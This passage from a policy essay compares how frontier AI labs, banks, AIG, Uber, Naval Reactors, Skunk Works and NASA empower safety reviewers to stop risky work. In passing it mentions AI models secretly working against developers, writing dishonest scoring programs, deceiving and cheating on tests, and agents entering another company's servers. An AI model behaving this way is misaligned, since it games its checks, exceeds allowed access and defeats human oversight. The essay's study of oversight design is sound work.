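
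Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI classified Astra as critical, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before publishing a new version. OpenAI did add safeguards in the meantime, but the people the rule was meant to restrain were deciding what would satisfy it while the work continued.

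The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds little to the advisory group's power. For models the framework covers, OpenAI commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable, informed by the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". An auditor or regulator could later check that record, but the framework doesn't require the group's consent.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The officer also had to approve relevant training and deployment decisions, which is closer to a veto than anything OpenAI's advisory group has. But Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, was also the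 company's chief science officer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was far more likely than an outsider to be informed, and his interests were closer to the researchers'.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, committees such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The framework did not specify which council would act in a given case or what would happen if its members disagreed. Both companies revise these policies often, so the arrangements below are the ones in force at the dates given.

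| Company and document | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with the October 2025 agreements | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee for releases |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, through its ordinary powers over management |
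| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the response plan | One or more internal councils | Not specified |

None of these documents explains who sets reviewers' pay or decides their promotions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership funds the work, and Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that the policy had enough resources. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether reviewers with a formal right to object can do so against their manager's wishes without hurting their careers.

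### Internal audit and the three lines

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The people who do the work manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether the arrangement works and report to the board instead of management. In an AI company, the eight researchers would be responsible for containing their own experiment, the safety review department would question their plan, and an auditor would later examine whether those questions had made any difference.

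AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies lack internal auditors. In his view, auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. Directors mostly learn about risk from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An auditor who reports directly to the board raises the directors' chance of being informed (E in Aghion and Tirole's equations) without making them depend on those executives.

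Internal audit would not normally stop an experiment. An auditor might sample 20 approvals and find that in 14 of them the reviewer never opened the training logs. The board would then know that its safety review was mostly a formality, and could order a change. That could prevent the next bad approval, but it would come too late to stop a run that was already going wrong.

Schuett raised several objections to his own proposal. Internal audit adds friction, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The friction seems the easiest to accept, since auditors can examine finished reviews without delaying current experiments. Capture is more serious, and companies usually try to prevent it by having the board approve the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, which is the opposite of how OpenAI fills its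 advisory group. That protection is weaker where the directors also run the company.

The hardest problem may be finding auditors with enough technical skill. An auditor can confirm that the reviewers followed their procedure without knowing whether the procedure could catch a model that writes dishonest scoring programs. Few people can judge that, and the research teams want to hire them too. A company could lend the auditors a technical expert for each audit, provided the expert hadn't worked on the experiments sampled for that audit.

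### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside assessors might have the necessary skill without depending on the company for their careers. OpenAI signed up four organisations in November 2026, two months after Altman promised outsiders employee-like access. Its protocols for them cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what each organisation would do.

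| Assessor | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
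| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training |

These evaluators get much more access than outside evaluators used to. METR can sample checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training), read monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the chosen run. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training runs.

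But OpenAI controls how far that access extends. It approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides on every request for more material. According to NPR, Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't already approved. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

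The missing messages matter because an outsider who reads only the material listed in a contract could easily miss an observation like the one about the agents' message board. That observation never reached the leaders who dealt with the July outage. An outsider who read staff messages might have connected it to the outage.

The assessors' independence also varies. OpenAI covers the cost of Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but does not otherwise pay it. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible future sale could still influence an assessor's judgement.

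The published terms let the assessors examine, report and complain, but give them no right to stop a training run. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee if that fails. The terms mainly cover disputes over access, redactions and other conditions of the assessment. Nothing prevents an assessor from using the same route to report a dangerous run, but the terms set no deadline for a response and don't require anyone to pause the work in the meantime.

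The assessors have some influence because they can publish their findings. Transluce controls its own report and can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public might therefore never see a damning finding about a successor to Internal Model 1, although the committee would, because it receives Transluce's unredacted report.

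*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalation. The pilots fall short of this, partly because they are temporary. A six-week visit can establish whether a monitoring system works, but it can't give anyone regular power over experiments that start after it ends. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and a right to trigger a temporary pause would be a useful addition.

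### What happened at US banks

Banks have employed chief risk officers for decades, so they offer some evidence on whether strong internal reviewers reduce losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large US bank holding companies (the parent firms that own banks) between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid executives and was paid more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often.

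Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better operating and stock market results during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares fell less on their worst days. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. This is evidence that strong risk control doesn't always cost a company money.

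It is hard to tell whether powerful risk officers cause safer lending. A cautious chief executive might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the loans could have been safer whoever held the post. Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with themselves over time, which removes the effect of differences that never change, such as a long-standing conservative culture. It doesn't remove the effect of a change in attitude that alters both the risk officer's standing and the bank's lending. The comparison could also understate how useful the risk function is, because a bank that is about to take more risk may strengthen the function first.

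The index also measures status as much as independence. A risk officer paid nearly as much as the chief executive has influence within the bank, but may also have a large bonus at stake. And a bank's owners can punish its managers when the share price falls, while people hurt by an accident at an AI laboratory may have no such power. The study is still the closest thing to a statistical test of reviewers' real authority. An AI company could easily copy its method by publishing how the rank and pay of its head of safety review compare with those of its head of research.

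### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented, including the probabilities. It treats the chance of stopping a dangerous project as the product of three others:

chance of stopping = visibility × detection × authority

Visibility is the chance that the reviewer sees the relevant evidence. Detection is the chance that a reviewer who sees it recognises the danger. Authority is the chance that the work stops in practice once the reviewer objects, whatever power the policy gives the reviewer.

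| Arrangement | Visibility | Detection | Authority | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote independent reviewers | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Embedded reviewers without power | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Embedded reviewers backed by an independent stopping power | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The remote reviewers can nearly always stop what they object to, but they miss most of the danger. Giving them perfect authority would raise their result only from 0.27 to 0.30. Raising their visibility from 0.50 to 0.90, perhaps by letting them read the logs directly, would raise it to 0.49. The embedded reviewers without power recognise the danger about three times in four but then lose most of the arguments.

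Detection is slightly lower in the last row because researchers may tell less to someone who can stop their work, as Aghion and Tirole's account of communication suggests. The drop from 0.80 to 0.75 is a guess, but detection would have to fall to about 0.38 before reviewers who can stop the work did no better than embedded reviewers who can't. The power to stop work would therefore still be worth having if it made researchers a good deal more secretive, but not if they hid more than about half of what they now reveal.

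Reviewers also stop harmless work. Suppose 5 of every 100 projects are dangerous, and a reviewer who sees the evidence on a harmless project wrongly objects to it 10 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees the evidence on all 100 projects would then object to 9 or 10 harmless ones on average.

| Arrangement | Dangerous projects stopped, of 5 | Harmless projects stopped, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote independent reviewers | 1.4 | 4.3 |
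| Embedded reviewers without power | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Embedded reviewers backed by an independent stopping power | 3.0 | 7.7 |

Giving embedded reviewers the power to stop work prevents about 1.5 more dangerous projects but also stops about 4 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous project does more than 2.7 times as much damage as wrongly stopping a harmless one. If only 1 project in 100 is dangerous, it has to do about 14 times as much. People who fear a catastrophe will easily accept either ratio, but people who expect a wasted week of computing and an embarrassing blog post may not. Much of the argument between researchers and reviewers is about which of these outcomes they expect. Short pauses that disrupt little work would narrow the disagreement, because false alarms would then do less damage.

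Multiplying the three numbers assumes that they are independent, and they probably aren't. Reviewers who keep losing arguments may stop looking carefully, so low authority can also reduce detection. The formula also counts only the projects that the researchers propose, but a reviewer with real power may lead the eight to drop a reckless plan before anyone else sees it, or to add a safer environment without waiting for an objection. Finally, the formula ignores timing. If somebody halts a run an hour after its agents enter another company's servers, it counts as a success, the same as if the reviewer had refused the run at the planning stage.

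## Historical cases of separate units and their overseers

The worked example used invented numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. But after a large enough disaster, investigators with legal powers often reconstruct who knew what and who could have acted. They have done this for three separate units whose overseers failed: an investment office at JPMorgan, a derivatives business at AIG and Uber's self-driving group. Naval Reactors and Lockheed's Skunk Works are also separate units, but they work under tighter rules.

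### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion in 2012. Its head, Ina Drew, reported to the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. A few of the office's traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. They tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and it lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

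The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April 2012, so its overseers had plenty of warnings. A breach triggered a notice but did not force anyone to sell anything. Recipients mostly tolerated the breach, raised the limit or disputed the measurement.

One of these limits used value at risk, the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January the office's value at risk pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the limit. At the end of the month the office adopted a new model, which lowered its value at risk from $132 million to $66 million without any comparable cut in its positions.

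An analyst who worked for the unit's traders had built the new model, and staff entered its data by copying figures between spreadsheets. A year later, JPMorgan's task force found an arithmetic mistake in it. A formula for measuring how much a rate had moved should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer would be 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. The mistake halved the apparent volatility of any rate run through the formula. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model while the office was pressing for it because of the breaches.

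The office had its own risk staff, whose new chief took over in early 2012 with no experience as a risk manager. In late February, another of the bank's measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which turned out to be nearly exact. The office's most senior market risk officer called the numbers "garbage". He may have believed that, since the measure was new and the result was far outside anything the office had seen. But he worked beside the people whose positions had produced the projection, and nobody further away insisted on an explanation.

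A separate group in the office, with very few staff, checked the prices that traders put on their positions. By the middle of March the traders were valuing the portfolio $432 million more favourably than at mid-market prices, the usual convention. The group still passed the quarter-end valuations with small adjustments, because it accepted any price within the range dealers were quoting.

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had less information because the bank left the portfolio out of some reports and sent others late or not at all. The regulator received some notices of breached limits but failed to pursue them.

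Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, and they obeyed, but she could have given that order in January. By late March the positions were too large to sell without moving the market against the traders, so most of the loss came after the order. A trader who stops buying immediately can still need months to sell existing positions.

### AIG Financial Products

AIG Financial Products was a subsidiary of AIG, one of the world's largest insurers. It had its own offices in Connecticut and London, its own president, Joseph Cassano, and its own bonus pool. It sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a security defaults. Many covered the safest slices of securities built from mortgages, including subprime ones. When those securities lost value, buyers could demand cash as a guarantee that AIG would pay.

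The demands on AIG reached tens of billions of dollars in the summer of 2008, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and total government assistance reached $182 billion. The panel blamed a poor risk-management structure along with weak regulation.

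Andrew Forster, one of the subsidiary's senior executives, told the official inquiry into the crisis that AIG's own Credit Risk Committee gave final approval for the swaps. Forster (2010) had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but his description of the process is specific. He said the subsidiary's staff did most of the analysis for each approval memo. They used a model to estimate how likely it was that defaults would exhaust the layers that absorbed losses before AIG's, and the estimated likelihood was always very low.

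The committee could therefore refuse, but it was judging the subsidiary's own account of the danger. The model also measured the wrong danger. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked AIG for almost $2 billion because the market value of the swaps had fallen, according to ThinkAdvisor's summary of the inquiry's findings, *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). Such demands could use up AIG's cash even if the securities never defaulted.

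By 2005, some executives had begun to worry about how much subprime debt underlay the contracts. The subsidiary sold another $36 billion of swaps that year. It completed 37 further deals between September 2005 and July 2006, one of them on a security that was 93 per cent subprime.

#### The accountant who might "pollute the process"

Joseph St. Denis joined the subsidiary in June 2006 as its vice president for accounting policy. AIG had created the post partly so that its own accountants could see what the subsidiary was doing. For each unusual transaction, he met the traders, wrote a memo on how to account for it, and cleared the memo with two groups of accountants at AIG. The subsidiary's president and finance chief did not normally review his work. In a letter that a congressional committee subpoenaed, St. Denis (2008) described himself as a "control point and window" for AIG.

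He was an embedded reviewer with a channel to people outside the subsidiary, but the subsidiary employed him, assessed him and paid his bonus. This caused no trouble while the business was calm. In June 2007 Cassano praised him and told him to keep working closely with the parent's accountants.

The praise stopped once credit markets began to seize up. In August Cassano shouted at St. Denis for finding accounting errors at a gas company in which the subsidiary was investing, and told him he worked for Cassano, not the parent. In early September St. Denis returned from holiday to find a new organisation chart on his desk. It put him under the subsidiary's controller, previously his equal, who he believed would control his contact with the parent.

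St. Denis resigned, withdrew his resignation a day later when Cassano gave him assurances, and resigned for good on 1 October, giving up a guaranteed bonus of $325,000. He wrote that in his last week, Cassano told him he had been deliberately kept out of valuing the swaps: "I was concerned that you would pollute the process." St. Denis took this to mean that Cassano was worried about transparency.

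This is one man's account, written a year later about a boss he had fallen out with. The subsidiary had already sold the swaps on subprime debt before it excluded him, so AIG would still have owed the cash if he had stayed involved. Valuing swaps was not his speciality, but with him involved AIG might have recognised the problem sooner and had more of the following year to raise capital. Nobody can say whether the extra time would have been enough.

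#### The parent's weak hold

AIG's risk controls looked respectable on paper. Its former chief executive, Sullivan (2010), told the inquiry that specialists in credit, market, operational and later liquidity risk reported to a chief risk officer, who reported regularly to two board committees. Until early 2008 the chief risk officer also reported to the finance chief, Bensinger. But Bensinger (2010) testified that he became aware of certain collateral calls only while closing the accounts for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2007, although Goldman had demanded collateral in July.

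When the parent did examine the swaps, it mostly saw the subsidiary's own account of them. In late September, at a meeting in Connecticut, Cassano's staff presented the swaps to the parent's controller as still showing an overall gain. On 5 December Cassano told investors that the estimated loss was $1.5 billion. *The 12/5/07 Representation* (2010), a summary of the evidence on that figure, describes two adjustments in one of the calculations behind it, of $3.6 billion and $732 million, which together were nearly three times the reported loss.

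Six days before the investor meeting, the outside auditor had warned AIG that it might have a material weakness in managing these risks. InsuranceNewsNet's *Greenberg, Whistleblower Both Fault AIG Internal Controls* reports that the chief executive nonetheless told investors that AIG was confident in its valuations. A federal regulator later wrote to the board that corporate management's oversight of the valuation process had a "material weakness", according to Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk* (2008).

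The bonus system made it harder to speak up. As St. Denis understood it, 30 cents of every dollar of the subsidiary's operating earnings went into its bonus pool, and those earnings excluded changes in the market value of derivatives. Staff could therefore earn a bonus on the fees from a swap while the swap's value collapsed.

### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber tested self-driving cars through a separate division, the Advanced Technologies Group. On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, was watching a video on a phone.

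*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's official account of the crash. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers contributed, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture.

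The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

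Uber had also removed other protections one at a time. Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode because it was incompatible with the company's own system. The unit programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that it would not stop suddenly for hazards that were not there. Less than five months before the crash, the unit cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A second person might have noticed the phone. Each change had a reason, but together they left one person, late in the evening, as the only reliable protection for anyone in the road.

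Nobody in the unit was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these changes. The unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and Streetsblog USA reports that investigators also found it lacked dedicated safety staff and proper operating procedures. Cameras in the cars recorded the drivers, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely used the recordings to check whether drivers were paying attention.

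Oversight from outside the company was weaker still. Arizona let Uber test on public roads without first examining a safety plan, and suspended the tests only after Herzberg's death. Federal guidelines encouraged companies to publish assessments of their own safety but did not require it. One of the NTSB's recommendations was to make these assessments mandatory for anyone testing self-driving systems. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety regulator, responded the following March.

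Uber then added most of the missing safeguards. It put a second person back in the cars, monitored drivers in real time and set up a safety management system. None of this required a technical breakthrough, and the company could have done it while keeping the unit just as separate.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is the US government office that designs the Navy's nuclear reactors and regulates their safety. Most countries try to keep those jobs separate. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, but Congress kept the two jobs together in the naval programme.

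Hyman Rickover built the naval nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s and ran it until the end of January 1982. The day after he retired, Ronald Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the "basic structure, policies, and practices" developed under him (U.S. Code, 2012). Congress made the order binding until a law changes it, and restated this in December 2025 (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025). Unlike Cassano, an energy secretary who found the director obstructive could not simply change the organisation chart.

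The text held by the Reagan Library (1982) puts one person in charge of two offices, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Navy. That person must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, needs the president's approval and serves for eight years. The term can end early only if the secretaries of energy and the Navy both agree. Eight years is the longest standard posting in the US military, and most of the officials who might press for a ship to sail early serve for less time.

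The director's authority covers the whole life of a reactor, from research and design through inspection, testing and operating procedures to disposal. The director is also responsible for the reactors' safety and for training the people who run them. The director can refuse a component or keep a crew from operating a plant without first persuading another department.

Within the Department of Energy, the director reports to the secretary through the head of the nuclear security agency but can also go to the secretary directly, under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*. Within the Navy, the director reports to the most senior officer and has direct access to the civilian secretary. The office keeps its own representatives at the shipyards and laboratories, and they report directly to the director rather than to the managers of those sites.

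The Navy says it has had no reactor accidents since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. This record is self-reported and much of the evidence is classified, but a serious release of radioactivity in a foreign port would have been hard to hide.

Rickover also abandoned exploratory work that disappointed him. The Navy's second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, used a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which was expected to be more efficient than water. The reactor leaked and was hard to repair, so Rickover had it replaced with a water-cooled one. Because he had sponsored the design and could judge its faults himself, no reviewer had to persuade him.

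The arrangement depends heavily on the director, because few people can overrule a director who misjudges a danger. The civilian regulator has reviewed new naval designs as an adviser, but it cannot refuse a licence. The programme has also spent most of its life refining one type of reactor, with money from Congress and no competitor. An AI team trying an unfamiliar training method knows much less about what can go wrong.

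### Skunk Works

Lockheed's Skunk Works has built advanced and often secret aircraft since 1943. Its founder, Kelly Johnson, wrote 14 rules for running it, which are still in use according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*. The rules gave the unit's manager nearly complete control of a programme and had the manager report directly to a division president or higher.

The Skunk Works rules kept most people out of its projects. Libarynth's copy of them, *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works*, includes an instruction to restrict the number of people connected to a project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 per cent of the usual staff. Another rule, in Buteau's paraphrase, is to control outsiders' access to the project and its people.

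Despite the secrecy, the military customer was to have its own small project office, which worked with Lockheed's engineers daily. Johnson wanted as few reports as possible but a thorough record of important work. A monthly review covered the money spent, the money committed and the expected total by the end of the project. He also kept an inspection system that the Air Force and the Navy had approved, but he wanted suppliers to do more of the basic checks so that Lockheed did not repeat them.

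A small customer office could probably see more than a large one that received only reports. It could also stop the work, because the military was paying and could cancel the aircraft. This protected the customer from late, expensive or useless aircraft, which was the main purpose of the rules. Lockheed praises the unit for solving problems "quickly, quietly and affordably".

The rules are weak evidence about safety. They assigned initial flight testing to the contractor, on the reasoning that a company that doesn't test its own aircraft soon loses the ability to design them. That is a good argument about skill, but the arrangement gives the designers a large say in whether their aircraft is ready to fly. No rule created a reviewer who could ground an aircraft against the manager's wishes.

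The accident record does not show whether Skunk Works' rules made its aircraft safer or more dangerous. Lockheed test pilot Milo Burcham died in 1944 when the fuel pump failed on an early P-80, the unit's first jet. Nobody had briefed him on a newly fitted backup pump. Accidents later destroyed 12 of the 32 SR-71 spy planes, although only one crew member died. The SR-71 flew at three times the speed of sound, so there is no ordinary aircraft to compare it with, and the Air Force was flying most of those that crashed. Skunk Works does show that a unit can be secretive and fast while keeping records and letting a knowledgeable outsider in every day.

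### Comparing the five

| Unit | What was separate | What overseers could see | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office | Traders, risk staff and price checkers | Hundreds of breached limits, softened by a faulty model | Drew, Dimon and the bank's risk chief | A loss of at least $6.2 billion |
| AIG Financial Products | A subsidiary with its own president and bonus pool | Mainly the subsidiary's own analysis | AIG's credit committee and senior executives | Cash demands that led to a government rescue |
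| Uber's self-driving unit | A testing division without a safety department | Recordings of drivers that staff rarely checked | The unit's managers, Uber's executives and Arizona | One death |
| Naval Reactors | An office within two government departments | Nearly everything, through its own representatives | The director | No reported reactor accident |
| Skunk Works | A small, secretive design group | Daily work and monthly costs, for the customer's office | The customer and Lockheed's executives | Celebrated aircraft and an unclear safety record |

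All five units were separate, so separation alone cannot explain why some did so much worse than others. At AIG, the securities-lending business, which other parts of the group ran, had lost about as much as the swaps by September 2008. Bringing Cassano's unit back into the main company would not have affected those losses.

Separation may still have made things worse. It let Cassano change who reported to whom, and it let JPMorgan's traders work with risk staff who sat in the same office. Separation could have improved oversight if the overseers had reported to someone outside the unit. Where a company draws the boundary seems to matter less than whether the reviewers' careers depend on the unit they review.

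Information problems help explain these failures, but they differed by company. AIG's finance chief learned late of demands that the subsidiary had been receiving for weeks. At JPMorgan, warnings did reach overseers, including Dimon in one case, but people close to the traders explained them away. At Uber, nobody watched the recordings. More data would have helped AIG's committee, but JPMorgan needed someone skilled and detached enough to believe the data it had.

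People at all three companies had formal authority to stop, so "lack of stopping power" is also a poor description if it means power on paper. Dimon could have refused a higher limit, AIG's committee could have rejected a swap, and any of several managers at Uber could have kept the cars off the road. But they depended on others to tell them when to use that authority, and no rule made continuing harder than stopping. If each breach had automatically forced JPMorgan's traders to shrink their positions, the traders would have had to make a successful case for continuing in January.

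At Naval Reactors, the person who could stop the work also understood it. This arrangement ought to fail by the usual standard for a good reviewer, because the organisation that builds the reactors also has authority over their safety. But its director has no bonus tied to the number of ships delivered and is very hard to dismiss. If an AI company let its head of research approve the eight researchers' experiment, it would combine the same jobs without the conditions that seem to make this tolerable, unless it also dealt with that person's shares, deadlines and job security.

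Poor information and unused power therefore fit the three failures better than separation does. But it is easy to fit an explanation to five cases whose outcomes are known, especially if the explanation is loose enough to take a different form in each case.

A more serious problem is that this section includes JPMorgan, AIG and Uber because something went badly wrong at each, which researchers call selecting on the outcome. If 700 separate units had weak oversight and 300 had strong oversight, and 1 in 100 of each kind had a disaster, there would be seven disasters under weak oversight and three under strong. Somebody who studied only the disasters would find weak oversight in most of them and might blame it, even though the risk was identical. The number of units with weak oversight that never had a disaster is unknown, because nobody holds hearings about them.

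Hindsight also biases the record of failures. After a disaster, investigators read thousands of emails looking for ignored warnings, and in any large organisation they will find some. A risk officer who calls a projection garbage and turns out to be right never appears in a Senate report. Late in 2011, the same JPMorgan traders made about $400 million on a bet that paid off when the parent of American Airlines went bankrupt. Someone listing successful separate units at the end of that year might have included theirs. Choosing Naval Reactors and Skunk Works as examples introduces the opposite bias, because they are well known for having succeeded.

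The failures can still disprove overly broad rules. The JPMorgan case shows that warning someone with the power to act does not guarantee action, and St. Denis's case shows that the unit that pays a reviewer can cut off his contact with the parent company. They can't show how often either happens. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of US banks came closer to measuring this because it included banks that never made the news. Nobody has done the same for exploratory research units. That would mean recording now who reviews each unit and who can stop it, before anyone knows which will have an accident.

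## Historical cases of independent and in-house safety reviewers

NASA, the US Navy, Boeing and the Atomic Energy Commission all had to decide how far to separate safety reviewers from the people whose work they checked. They argued about who employed, paid and informed the reviewers, and rarely about moving the work itself into a separate unit, as AIG and Uber had done. The best accounts again come from official investigations, most of which followed fatal accidents, so hindsight affects this evidence too.

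### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle came apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure were as much to blame as the foam.

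After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office without that authority, and most safety staff still depended on programmes for their funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger disaster.

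The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's space centres, so its budget affected how much safety work it got. The safety experts' livelihoods also depended on the programme they were checking. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and many of NASA's safety managers wanted central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it by 2003.

The reviewers also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. They could approve the programme's engineering or argue against it in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". Unlike the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, they could not refuse a project.

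Some reviewers were hardly separate from the work they reviewed. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. Before each launch, the chief ran a safety assessment for headquarters that covered the chief's own work for the programme.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers running the mission gave the subject three minutes in their own meeting. Safety staff attended meetings at every level and said very little. Because managers had refused the request, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

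Dependence on programme money is only part of the explanation. Other engineers wrote worried emails that never reached the managers running the mission, and separate funding for safety staff would not have fixed that. The programme had also grown used to exceptions. It had granted waivers for 3,233 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. It had also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half while adopting the approach of ISO 9000, the quality standard in Benner and Tushman's patent study.

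### NASA's technical authority

As well as a stronger safety office, the board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

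The power to decide what counts as an anomaly may matter more than the power to veto a launch. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, so it did not trigger the reviews that a threat to the crew would have. A reviewer who can intervene only when someone else has labelled a problem dangerous depends on that person's judgment. The eight researchers could similarly avoid a review by recording a sudden jump in their model's scores as good progress.

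The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended. At first NASA followed the board's recommendation fairly closely. In 2003 it opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests, and by 2005 its chief engineer held the new technical authority and delegated it to named experts whom the programmes did not pay. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced this system. The authority passed from the chief engineer through the directors of the space centres to engineers who worked with a programme every day but answered to their centre. Safety and crew health had separate but similar lines of authority.

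In NASA's later design, reviewers work within programmes, which keeps them close to the hardware, but report to independent managers. Those managers are not entirely disinterested, because a centre director also wants programmes to bring work to the centre. NASA's rules for space flight programmes also let a manager who disagrees with a technical authority proceed at risk while the dispute moves up the hierarchy, as long as the next level of management knows.

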